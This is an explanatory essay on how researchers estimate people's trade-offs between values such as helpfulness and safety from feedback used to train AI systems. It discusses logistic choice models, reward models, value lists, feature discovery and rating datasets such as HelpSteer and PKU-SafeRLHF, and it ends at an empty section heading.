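# Estimating how people trade one value against another from feedback on AI systems

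## What a value trade-off is and what feedback can show about it

Companies train AI assistants partly on the judgements of people who read several answers to the same request and say which is best. The answer that is better in one respect is often worse in another. Suppose a woman with high blood pressure asks an assistant whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back. Answer A tells her that a few days at a low dose is probably fine, gives the dose, explains that the drug can raise blood pressure and lists the signs that should make her stop. Answer B mentions the same risk in one sentence and tells her to see a pharmacist before she takes anything. A rater reads both and picks A, the fuller answer, over B, the more cautious one.

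An attribute is a quality of a response that a rater can score separately, such as helpfulness, safety or length. An overall judgement is a choice between whole responses, or one score for a whole response. Suppose answer A scores 5 for helpfulness and 3 for safety on a scale from 1 to 5, while answer B scores 3 and 4. A rater who picks A gains two points of helpfulness and gives up one point of safety. If she cares only about these two attributes and chooses without error, a point of safety is worth less to her than two points of helpfulness. If she picks B instead, it is worth more. A single choice therefore gives only an upper or a lower limit on what a point of safety is worth to her, and that limit may be wrong if she made a mistake or was influenced by another attribute, such as length.

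The choice limits an exchange rate, which is the ratio of two weights. A weight is how much the overall judgement changes when one attribute rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. If the rater's weights are 0.8 for helpfulness and 1.2 for safety, the ratio of safety to helpfulness is 1.5, so she would give up 1.5 points of helpfulness for one more point of safety.

Economists call this ratio the marginal rate of substitution. CORE Econ's textbook unit *Doing the best you can* explains it with the example of Karim, who values free time and money to spend. He would give up €94 for one more hour when he has 15 free hours a day and €540, but only €32 when he has 19 hours and €282. His rate depends on how much he already has of each, which a pair of fixed weights can't capture. Similarly, raising an answer's safety score from 1 to 2 may well matter more than raising it from 4 to 5, but a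 single weight averages over both.

Karim earns €30 an hour, so an extra free hour costs him €30, however much he would have been willing to pay. CORE Econ calls the line of best available combinations the feasible frontier, and distinguishes the trade-off this frontier forces on him from the one he is willing to make. For an AI system, the frontier, also called the Pareto frontier, is the set of attainable results in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse.

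### Three meanings of "trade-off"

Writing about AI often fails to separate trade-offs in what a model can produce from trade-offs in what people want. In a single sentence of *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee and Cho (2026) say that values such as helpfulness and harmlessness "trade off against one another", which is about the model, and that "different users want different trade-offs", which is about people. Other authors use the term for something else, a correlation in a table of scores.

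The combinations of safety and helpfulness that a model can achieve may improve without any change in people's preferences. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one language model in several ways. Training on safety data alone made 90% of its answers harmless, but it won only 36% of helpfulness comparisons, against 50% for the starting model. Training on helpfulness data alone made 30% of answers harmless and gave a 68% win rate. When they trained on both kinds of data, building the training pairs from 16 sampled answers to each prompt, 99.5% of answers were harmless and the win rate was 54%. This beat the safety-only model on both measures, so that model was far from the frontier of what was attainable. A real conflict remained between 54% and 68% helpfulness, and Huang and colleagues blame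 much of it on the prompts. On purely safety-related requests, over 30% of answers got the lowest helpfulness score, and drawing 64 answers instead of 16 did not raise the ceiling. Rewriting the training prompts so that each called for several qualities at once raised the average reward by 4.6%.

Correlations are easier to misread. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested how well reward models, which score responses, pick the more helpful or the more harmless of two answers. Among the top ten models, the rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness correlated at −0.57, which they took as a sign of a trade-off. But this correlation is between the models' skills at judging the two qualities, not between the qualities themselves, and it depends on which models are included. Across all nineteen models, averages of the published scores correlate at about +0.77, because models that are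 poor at one task tend to be poor at the other. Looking only at the top ten leaves out the models that are weak at both, and that alone pushes the correlation down.

*EvoPref* (2026), which set out to collect models with different balances of helpfulness and harmlessness, reports a correlation of −0.67 between the two and presents this as confirmation that they conflict. However, a collection assembled for that kind of variety is almost bound to show a negative correlation. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *We Need an Adaptive Interpretation of Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Principles*, cite research pointing both ways, including one study that found a positive correlation. These results don't contradict each other, because the sign depends on which models or answers are compared. A rater with weights of 0.8 and 1.2 could read answers from either kind of collection without her weights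 changing.

A trade-off is an exchange rate only if it describes what people would accept, and medicine has well-worked examples. In *Preferences for treatment outcomes in rectal cancer*, Miles, Steele and colleagues (2025) ran a discrete choice experiment, a survey in which people choose between options whose attributes the researcher varies. Each person made eight choices between two treatments, which differed in bowel symptoms, the chance that the cancer would return (from 1 to 16 in 100) and whether the patient would have a stoma, an opening in the abdomen that empties into a bag. Among 372 patients who had no stoma, the fitted weight on having one was −1.290, and the weight on recurrence was −7.884 for a change in risk from zero to certainty. Dividing the stoma weight by the recurrence weight gives about 0.16, which means these patients would accept roughly 16 percentage points more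 risk of recurrence to avoid a stoma (the published figure is 16.3).

That figure is slightly above the widest gap in risk the survey offered, 15 points, so it is best read as showing that these patients would accept a gap of at least about that size. For the 269 patients who already lived with a stoma, the weight was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero, so Miles and colleagues computed no rate for them. A pooled estimate, which fits one set of weights to everybody, was 10.5 points. That doesn't match either group of patients or the people without cancer, whose figure was 13.8.

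The common unit can be anything people understand and dislike enough. *Population preferences for non-pharmaceutical interventions to control the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*, a survey on pandemic restrictions, used added risk of infection to measure how much people disliked events such as a fall in income.

People may refuse to trade some values at any rate. A rater may hold, for example, that no amount of helpful detail makes up for a dangerous dose, in which case there is no exchange rate to estimate. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, show the problem with using fixed weights for such a rule. Their AI agent adds up the weighted values of finishing a task and obeying a rule of conduct, then chooses by a logistic formula. If the task has any positive weight, a valuable enough task makes the agent break the rule almost every time, even in situations where people never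 reward breaking it. The ibuprofen example has the same flaw on a smaller scale. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 1.2 for safety, a four-point gain in helpfulness outweighs a two-point loss of safety, whatever those two points represent. Anyone estimating an exchange rate should therefore first check whether people are willing to trade the two values.

### The logistic choice model

People do not choose with perfect consistency, so turning choices into weights takes a choice model, a formula that converts the difference in value between two responses into the probability that a rater picks each one. Nearly everyone working with preference data uses the logistic form, named after Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952:

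P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(A) − V(B))))

Here V is the value of a response to the rater. In the running example, V is 0.8 × helpfulness + 1.2 × safety, which is 7.6 for answer A and 7.2 for answer B. The difference of 0.4 gives A a 60% probability of being chosen. A rater with these weights would still pick B 40% of the time, so a single choice of B would not show that the weights are wrong.

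Doubling both weights raises the difference to 0.8 and the probability to 69%, but leaves the exchange rate at 1.5. The factor that multiplies both weights is called the scale, and it grows as choices become less random. It cancels when one weight is divided by the other, so a careless rater and a careful one can have the same exchange rate but very different weights.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions. Preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A single number captures the worth of a response. Only the difference between two responses' numbers matters, and it makes no difference who is rating. Suppose one answer scores 5 for helpfulness and 3 for safety, and another scores 3 and 4. With fixed weights, choosing between them counts as the same choice as one between an answer scored 3 and 2 and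 an answer scored 1 and 3, because the differences are identical, although Karim would not have seen the two choices as the same.

None of these assumptions is literally true of people. In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on training models with human feedback, Lambert notes that preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on framing and can become intransitive when the material is complex. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats the formula as a local approximation and adds that labels also reflect fatigue, task instructions and disagreement about values. For exchange rates, the most worrying assumption is probably that raters are interchangeable. Carelessness mostly shrinks the scale, which cancels out of the exchange rate, but mixing people with different rates produces an average that may describe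 none of them, as it did with the cancer patients.

### How feedback trains a model, and what a single score hides

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train an assistant from people's judgements, and it has three steps. First, a language model writes several answers to each of many prompts, and people say which they prefer. Second, another model, called the reward model, learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. Third, the developers train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The second step uses the logistic model again, and *From Approximation to Emergence* describes it as logistic regression on differences in reward.

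So the reward model contains exchange rates, even if nobody intended it to. If it scores A at 7.6 and B at 7.2, A's two extra points of helpfulness outweigh B's one extra point of safety in this case. But nobody can recover the rate from the scores alone. Weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 1.2 for safety produce the gap of 0.4, and so do weights of 0.3 and 0.2, because 2 × 0.3 − 0.2 is also 0.4. Both pairs therefore predict the same choice with the same probability. Yet safety matters more under the first pair, where a point of it is worth one and a half points of helpfulness, and less under the second, where it is worth two thirds of a point.

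According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a reward model's score ideally approximates the sum of an answer's qualities, each multiplied by its true weight. In practice, the model learns whatever the preferred answers have in common. If many of them are detailed or polite, it may reward detail and politeness even where they do not help. Lambert writes that the score also reflects tone, format, length, taste, the annotator's culture and the on-screen interface.

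Estimating trade-off rates requires multi-dimensional feedback, which scores each response on several attributes, ideally alongside an overall judgement. With enough pairs whose attribute scores vary, a regression can distinguish weights of 0.8 and 1.2 from weights of 0.3 and 0.2. Some researchers prefer not to merge the attributes at the outset. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that keep a separate reward for each objective and combine them through a utility function. The simplest such function is a weighted sum, which is sometimes too simple. Someone still has to supply the utility function, so combining the rewards later only postpones the question of what people would give up.

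### Asking, rating and ordinary use

A stated priority is what a person says matters to them when asked, apart from any particular response. A revealed preference is what their choices or ratings of actual responses imply. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared the two using PRISM, a public dataset whose participants first rated the importance of several attributes from 0 to 100 and then scored real answers from 21 language models. Among the 1,396 people they analysed, helpfulness averaged 89.6, factuality 88.7 and safety 80.5. Someone who rates helpfulness 90 and safety 80 has not said how much help she would give up for a safer answer. Dividing one rating by the other does not produce an exchange rate, because she could rate both highly without giving up any of either.

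Ratings of actual responses come closer, but they cost money. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts a smaller contract for preference data at around $500,000 and expects the buyer to throw some of the data away. Rating data are judgements collected by asking people to evaluate responses. Assistants also produce a huge amount of other evidence for free. A usage signal is anything people do while using an assistant in the ordinary way that may show a preference, such as a reaction, a correction, a repeated request or a return visit.

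Suppose the woman with the sore back gets the cautious answer B and writes back, "so how much can I take?" She may have wanted more help and been willing to accept less caution to get it, or she may have rung the pharmacist in the meantime. She never saw answer A, so she didn't choose between the two. Even in rating data, Lambert points out, the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and a thumbs-up on a single answer comes with no alternative.

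Estimating how people trade one value against another therefore raises three questions. Which values do people trade, and at what rates? How precisely can we estimate those rates from their judgements? And can signals from ordinary use, where nobody sets up the comparison or scores the attributes, replace ratings collected for the purpose?

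## Choosing which values to measure

A regression can only estimate weights for the attributes included in it, so researchers must first decide which attributes to include. One way is to list values in advance and ask raters to score every response on each of them. The other is to start from choices people have already made and search for features that distinguish the preferred responses from the rejected ones. A fixed list guarantees estimates for the values a researcher cares about, but it may miss something else that drove the choices. Searching the data can turn up attributes nobody thought of, but much of what it finds is features like the use of bold headings, which few people would call values.

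### Lists written in advance

The best-known list of values in the AI industry is "helpful, honest and harmless", which researchers at the AI company Anthropic proposed in 2021. Raters can easily keep it in mind, and it leaves only three pairs of values to compare, but it is vague. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, point out that OpenAI asked the annotators for its InstructGPT model to consider all three qualities, then reduced their feedback to a single reward.

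Researchers who study human values have longer lists. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values, including security, benevolence, achievement and tradition. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel place societies on two axes, one running from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression. Both schemes rest on decades of surveys in many countries. But they describe what people want from life, so it is hard to rate an AI system's answer about ibuprofen for achievement or self-expression.

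Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study shows how well such a list fits what people ask of AI. They read 1,500 answers to an open question in PRISM, the survey that also asked for importance ratings from 0 to 100. In these answers, people in 75 countries described in a few sentences how an AI model should behave. The researchers sorted the requests into 51 codes, most of them from ValueCompass, a framework that builds on Schwartz's theory. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of respondents. Politeness followed at 22%, then being easy to understand at 19% and prudence, which includes admitting uncertainty, at 18%. Nobody asked for ten of the codes, including forgiveness and inner harmony.

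The codes also don't match the values that AI developers want to trade against each other. Helpfulness falls under two codes, "utility" (22%) and one that combines being helpful with friendship and love (23%). Requests for safety mostly fell under "national security, family" (21%), while guardrails had a separate code. A rating task that used this list unchanged would therefore have no single score for helpfulness or for safety. The three-word list, by contrast, has no obvious place for politeness or clarity.

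Like PRISM's importance ratings, these percentages are not weights. Someone who doesn't mention safety may take it for granted. The coding is also fairly rough. Two people who coded the same sample had an agreement score of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The study is more useful for showing that people can mean different things by the same word. Some respondents who asked for truth wanted cited sources or expert consensus, while others wanted unpopular views that they thought AI models were suppressing. Two careful raters could therefore give the same answer opposite scores for truthfulness. Raters may also miss factual errors, in which case they can score only how truthful an answer looks. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 with factual claims in the responses, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases the user had picked the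 option with the most mistakes.

People disagree about whether some attributes are desirable. Of the 229 respondents who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. A pooled weight could therefore be small even if everyone in both groups cared a great deal about it.

### Searching the data for features

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, built a method that needs no list. It has four steps:

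1. A language model turns each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers in which texts with similar meanings get similar values. Subtracting one response's embedding from the other's gives a description of how the two differ, though not one that a person can read.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild these differences from a few active features. Movva and colleagues gave it 32 features for each dataset and let about four be active for any one pair. A positive value means that the first response has more of the feature, and a negative value means that the second has more.
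3. Another language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". A further model applies that description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these verdicts correlate with its values, and on average about 20 of the 32 pass.
4. A logistic regression predicts people's choices from one feature at a time, holding the difference in word count constant. The result is a change in win rate, for example 19 percentage points more for responses with headings, lists and bold type.

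They applied this to seven datasets: votes from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots; Community Alignment and PRISM, which both invited people to talk with AI models about values; Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which collects judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness; upvotes on Reddit; PKU-SafeRLHF, which is about safety; and the mixture of data behind the Tulu 3 model.

A handful of features scored 0.672 on average across five of the datasets, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. A reward model trained on the full text scored 0.766. The features achieved about 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. To check the features, Movva and colleagues compared them with 5,000 explanations that annotators had written for their choices. At least one of the four active features matched the explanation in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for four features picked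 at random from the inactive ones.

However, the results varied widely around this average. The features captured 93% of the reward model's improvement on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, the dataset closest to a trade between helpfulness and safety. This may be partly because the method uses only the responses, while the safety of an answer often depends on the question. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. The method would therefore probably miss correctness, the value that people in the PRISM survey asked for most often.

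Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences (the ways the two responses in a pair differ) from expressed preferences (the differences that predict which response people choose). If the two responses in every pair are equally secular or traditional, the dataset can't show whether people prefer secular or traditional responses. PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instructions but measure different preferences. The responses from PRISM's 21 models differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked one model for four responses with diverse values, and these differed in content, such as whether they mentioned social justice or the environment. Researchers can check how the responses differ before paying for ratings, because the first three steps of the method don't use people's choices.

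Estimating exchange rates requires weights from one regression that includes all the attributes. In published results from LMArena, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 points and Markdown formatting raised it by 19. Each figure comes from a separate regression that controlled only for length, so each may include part of the other's effect.

The method also doesn't determine how many values there are, so the length of the list is largely the researcher's choice. On Community Alignment, 32 features gave 24 distinct descriptions and 128 features gave 72, but across all the datasets, using 128 features didn't improve predictions on average.

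### Principles, reasons and readable reward models

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes an older method that produces sentences from the start. A language model reads pairs of responses along with people's choices and proposes principles that would explain them, such as "select the more polite output". The researchers group similar principles, keep one from each group, and count how often each would have picked the response that people picked. The best ones form a short "constitution". To test it, the researchers give it to a language model and count how many of the original choices the model reproduces.

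In their hardest test, Findeis and colleagues reversed the choices in a dataset, so the principles had to override the model's default preferences. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one written from just 65 pairs. They warn, however, that different constitutions may fit the same choices equally well, and that a good fit doesn't prove raters had those principles in mind. By default, the method also drops any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of pairs, which could easily remove a safety principle that matters a great deal in a few conversations.

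Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking each method's ten strongest features on each dataset. When each method's features were fitted together, 43 of the 50 from their own method significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 from *Inverse Constitutional AI*. *Inverse Constitutional AI* also did not detect the preference for unsafe answers on LMArena. However, its principles were broader, which may be an advantage for someone who wants a list of values.

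In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) have a language model list reasons for choosing each option in a pair, then condense the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions. These dimensions captured roughly 14–17% of the variation between options for moral dilemmas, films and wines, but 6% for AI responses. People may well ignore most of that variation, so 6% could still include much of what matters to them. However, the experiments in which the dimensions helped predict people's choices covered only dilemmas and films.

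Other researchers build sparse features into the reward model itself. In Zhang, Shi and colleagues' *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), the reward is a weighted sum of the active features' strengths. Features linked to harmful advice have negative weights, while those linked to calculation and programming have positive ones. An engineer can change a weight by hand. The model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick the better response, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1. *SparseRM* (2025) describes a similar design with a much smaller trainable part.

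So a reward model can have readable weights without losing accuracy. But these weights apply to how strongly features activate inside a network, which doesn't correspond to points on any scale a rater would recognise. The features' names are also unreliable. A language model labelled one feature as being about ethics, but that feature also responds to a stock offer to answer further questions.

A fixed list of values is probably the better starting point for estimating an exchange rate between two named values. Discovery is most useful afterwards, for finding values the list left out.

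### How a bad list distorts the exchange rate

Suppose the rater with weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 1.2 for safety also cares about accuracy, with a weight of 0.6. Suppose too that answers one point more helpful are on average half a point more accurate, and that accuracy has no link with safety. If nobody scores accuracy, the regression credits helpfulness with the accuracy that tends to come with it:

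fitted weight on helpfulness = 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.1

The weight on safety stays at 1.2, so the exchange rate falls from 1.5 points of helpfulness per point of safety to about 1.09. In a logistic model, the omission also shrinks all the weights a little, because the rest of accuracy's influence looks like randomness, but this largely cancels out of the ratio. *Visual Polarization Measurement Using Counterfactual Image Generation* (2025) gives the same rule for linear models in general, that the error is the omitted variable's effect multiplied by its link with the included one. Collecting more ratings of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this error.

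The error matters most when a more helpful answer is not also more accurate. Suppose a new answer is one point more helpful and 0.8 points less safe, but no more accurate. To the rater it is worse, because 0.8 − 0.96 = −0.16. By the fitted weights it is better, because 1.1 − 0.96 = +0.14. A company that trained an assistant on those weights would push it towards answers that this rater likes less.

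Overlapping values cause a different problem. If the list contains both "helpful" and "useful", and raters give them identical scores, the data determine only the sum of the two weights. Weights of 0.4 and 0.4 fit as well as 0.8 and 0, so the rate between safety and "helpful" alone could be 3 in one fit and 1.5 in the other. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that nobody can separate the effects of perfectly correlated attributes, and that separating strongly correlated ones takes a lot of data. If the differences on two attributes follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, they have opposite signs in only about 14% of pairs.

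When an AI judge adds up criteria without fitting weights, duplicate criteria count the same quality twice. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes deleting exact duplicates for this reason but keeping similar criteria, because agreement between several simulated evaluators may show that a criterion matters. Keeping similar criteria is reasonable when the number of criteria for a quality determines its weight. A regression is supposed to estimate the weights from the choices, and near-duplicates only make that harder.

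The hardest mistake to notice is treating a concrete feature as a measure of a value. Mentioning sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points among Community Alignment's raters, even though 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. After reading the examples, Movva and colleagues thought the raters were more likely penalising irrelevance, as when a response brought up sustainability to someone who had asked for help with building a website. Refusals on LMArena pose a similar problem, because a refusal is usually both safer and less helpful than the alternative. The 31-point penalty for refusing is therefore the net effect of trading helpfulness for safety, and can't be used to estimate the weight on either value.

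Length is the most common stand-in. Answer A in the ibuprofen example is longer than answer B, partly because it contains the dose and the warning signs. If raters also like length for its own sake, leaving length out of the regression inflates the weight on helpfulness. Holding length constant is also risky if the helpfulness scores are crude, because length may then be the better measure of how much useful information an answer contains. I would not treat either regression as the true one.

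According to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models often rely on surface features more heavily than the people whose choices they were trained on. *SteerRM* (2026) describes how engineers can suppress formatting features in a finished reward model, but by then the estimate of how people trade one value against another may already be wrong.

### A checklist for accepting a list

A few hundred pilot pairs are enough to catch the worst problems before the main round of ratings. A list is ready when it passes these checks:

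- Two people who score the same responses separately mostly agree. If they don't, ask what each was looking for, then sharpen the definition or split the attribute.
- The two responses in a pair often differ on every attribute. Without such differences there is nothing to estimate, however much people care.
- Every attribute adds something. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests imagining the list without a criterion: if only the allocation of points would change, the criterion is redundant. One criterion may still depend on another, as passing tests depends on code that compiles. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) puts the limit at 70% shared meaning.
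- Nobody has dropped an attribute just because it wins half the time. *PReMISE* (2026) treats such criteria, length among them, as weak signals of preference and removes them. But an attribute can win half the time because people disagree about it, or because responses that do well on it do badly on something else they value. The second case is exactly the trade-off that the researcher wants to measure.
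- The exchange rate survives additions. Fit the overall judgements on the listed attributes, then add length, formatting and the strongest discovered features one at a time. If a rate of 1.5 drops to 1.1 when one of them goes in, find out what that feature stands for before collecting more ratings.

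## Asking raters for judgements on several values

After choosing a list of attributes, a researcher has to decide what to ask raters to do with it. A rater who reads the two ibuprofen answers could score each one for helpfulness and safety, compare them on each attribute, pick the better answer overall, or pick one and explain why in writing. None of these tasks reveals an exchange rate by itself.

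### What each kind of judgement reveals

Attribute scores describe the answers but not how much of one value the rater would give up for another. Two raters can agree on every helpfulness and safety score and still choose different answers. Collecting more of these scores doesn't help, because giving them never requires a rater to choose between values. Averaging the scores hides this gap by setting every exchange rate to 1 without asking anyone. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) recounts that developers turned UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by GPT-4, into preferences by averaging four attribute scores.

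Comparisons on each attribute (A is more helpful, B is safer) are simpler and don't depend on how a rater uses a five-point scale, but they don't record how large the differences are. Combined with an overall choice, they show which value the rater put first, but not how much of the other value the rater gave up.

An overall choice has the opposite weakness, because the rater may have given something up but the data don't record what. She may have chosen answer A because it states the dose or because it is longer. A second person or a language model can score the answers afterwards, but those scores may not match what the first rater noticed. If she thought the two answers were equally safe, she didn't think she was giving up safety by choosing A, even if A later scores lower on safety.

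A written reason can indicate which attribute mattered to a rater, but not how much of another they would have given up for it. For example, "It tells me the dose" suggests that helpfulness mattered, but doesn't show how much safety the rater would have accepted losing. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) asked participants to rate how much each attribute had mattered to their choice, and these ratings have the same limitation.

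Raters need to give both attribute scores and an overall choice for the same pairs. The scores give the size of each gain and loss, and the choice shows whether the rater accepted the exchange.

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested richer feedback in a mushroom-picking game in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*. Some participants only chose the better of two mushrooms. Others also compared them feature by feature, and a third group did both and also described which features mattered. The researchers treated any feature that a description left out as irrelevant to that choice, so they swapped the two mushrooms' values on it to create a new training example with the same winner. Models trained on the third group's answers learned the right values from fewer examples.

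Each group had only 12 people, and they applied scoring rules the researchers gave them, not their own tastes. Comparing every feature took significantly longer than just choosing. The third group had more to do but did not take significantly longer, which suggests that the groups were too small to settle how much effort each method takes.

Treating a rater's silence about a value as indifference to it is dangerous when estimating exchange rates. Suppose a rater picks answer A, the less safe of two, "because it gives the dose" and doesn't mention safety. Swapping the two answers' safety scores produces a second example in which A wins and is also the safer answer. A higher weight on safety makes A's win less likely in the original pair and more likely in the copy, so the weight that best fits both examples is zero, even though the rater may have cared about safety and thought the dose was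 worth the loss.

### The HelpSteer collections

Researchers at the chip maker Nvidia have published the best-known data with both kinds of judgement. For Wang, Dong and colleagues' *HelpSteer2* (2024), about 1,000 raters in the United States scored two responses to each of 10,681 prompts on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people scored each response, and two more scored it if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Raters scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other, so that a large difference in quality would show up as a large difference in scores.

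In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters also said which of two responses was better, and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid. They then explained their choice in writing. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used over 6,400 raters and extended the approach to 40,476 pairs of responses, including some about programming and science and some in 13 languages other than English.

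| Attribute | Agreement on scores, HelpSteer2 | Reasons that discuss it, HelpSteer2-Preference | Reasons with a related keyword, HelpSteer3-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.791 | 77.5% | 16.5% |
| Correctness | 0.793 | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| Coherence | 0.428 | 30.3% | 49.5% |
| Verbosity | 0.548 | 23.6% | 31.2% |
| Complexity | 0.427 | 8.0% | 9.2% |

The agreement figures are weighted Cohen's kappas, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Raters agreed much less about coherence and complexity than about correctness. Noisy scores can bias an estimated exchange rate as well as make it less precise.

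The share of reasons that mention an attribute depends heavily on how they are counted. *HelpSteer2-Preference* used a language model to judge whether each reason discussed an attribute. *HelpSteer3-Preference* counted words such as "helpful" and "useful", which misses reasons that praise a helpful answer in different words. Even counts of the same keywords disagree. *HelpSteer2-Preference* found correctness words in 12.9% of the HelpSteer2 reasons, while *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports 67.7% for that dataset. Like the shares of requests in PRISM, these shares don't measure how much weight raters give each attribute. Coherence, for example, may come up rarely because nearly all the responses were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4.

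Agreement on the overall choice in *HelpSteer2-Preference* was initially only 0.489. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements of each pair, removed the 10% of pairs where even these three differed widely, and then removed another 22% whose average judgement rounded to zero. These steps raised agreement to 0.878. Such filtering is sensible for training a reward model, but it removes close calls, which is where trade-offs happen.

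Suppose three raters, each with a 60% chance of picking A, judge the ibuprofen pair and call their favourite "slightly better". They split two to one 72% of the time, and the average of a split rounds to zero, so the filter would usually discard this pair. When the filter keeps it, A wins 77% of the time instead of 60%, as if both weights were three times as large. The exchange rate stays the same as long as the raters share it. If they have different rates, the filter tends to remove the pairs that would show the difference.

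### Instructions that settle the trade-off in advance

The HelpSteer choices have a more basic problem as evidence of what people value. The guidelines for *HelpSteer2-Preference* rank four qualities: following instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity. Under these guidelines, "trade-offs should favor higher priority characteristics", so a rater who follows them picks the more correct answer, however badly formatted it is. A regression on such choices would still produce a finite exchange rate between correctness and formatting, but only because raters sometimes make mistakes or don't apply the rule strictly.

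The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* go further. Raters should normally let verbosity and complexity directly affect their choice only to break ties, and the choice should follow the helpfulness score, which the guidelines define as a rating of overall quality that takes the other four attributes into account. Helpfulness is therefore a second overall judgement. Including it in a regression alongside correctness would leave correctness with little or no weight, because correctness affects the choice through the helpfulness score. Anyone using these data to estimate a trade-off rate between two attributes such as correctness and verbosity should leave helpfulness out.

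Raters' overall scores don't fully determine which response they choose. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the difference in helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the strength of preference, but raters still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with the same helpfulness score.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* can't be used to estimate a rate for safety, because its raters had to skip requests for unsafe content and for medical, legal or financial advice. They would have skipped the ibuprofen question.

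Researchers can find this fault without statistics by checking whether the guidelines contain a sentence about what to do when two attributes conflict. If so, they can remove it for a random half of the raters and compare the exchange rates of the two halves. The difference shows how much of the original estimate came from whoever wrote the guidelines.

### Scoring helpfulness and harm separately

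*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) asked raters to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so they never had to trade one against the other. Raters first checked each response against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it was harmless in all of them. They then ranked pairs of responses once for helpfulness, ignoring harm, and once for harmlessness, ignoring helpfulness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a full and well-organised answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

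Ranking helpfulness and safety separately made raters more consistent. They agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when other raters gave only one overall preference. Dai and colleagues treat this as a reason to drop the overall preference, which is fair if the aim is labelling quality. But two people can agree about which answer is safer and which is more helpful and still choose differently, because they trade safety against helpfulness at different rates. Some of the lower agreement on overall preference may therefore come from the differences that a researcher estimating those rates wants to measure.

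Without an overall preference from raters, developers have to decide how to balance the values. Dai and colleagues trained their assistant to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm below a limit they chose. For comparison, they also trained versions with seven different fixed penalties for harm, from 0.01 to 100, but they could not determine from the rankings which penalty people would want.

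Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, collected separate rankings for helpfulness and safety, and also an overall preference for which raters weighed the two values themselves. The overall preference makes the dataset more useful for studying trade-offs, although the rankings don't measure how much more helpful one response is than another. Labels for minor, moderate and severe harm give some information about how much responses differ in safety. Raters also saw GPT-4's suggested labels and analysis, so their judgements are not entirely independent.

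In later work on images, Ji, Chen and colleagues found that simple safety labels were inconsistent because people looked at different parts of a picture (*Safe RLHF-V*, 2025). So they introduced a seven-point safety scale, from −3 to 3, and kept separate preferences for helpfulness and safety.

Telling raters to ignore a value doesn't guarantee that they can. One published example from *PKU-SafeRLHF* is a request for help with bribing an official. One response explains how to do it, and the other warns against it and suggests a lawyer. The raters preferred the warning for both harmlessness and helpfulness. Perhaps they thought a lawyer really would help more, or perhaps their disapproval of the first response affected their judgement of its helpfulness. Either way, the data don't show the apparent conflict between the two values.

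### Clinicians' choices and their own safety scores

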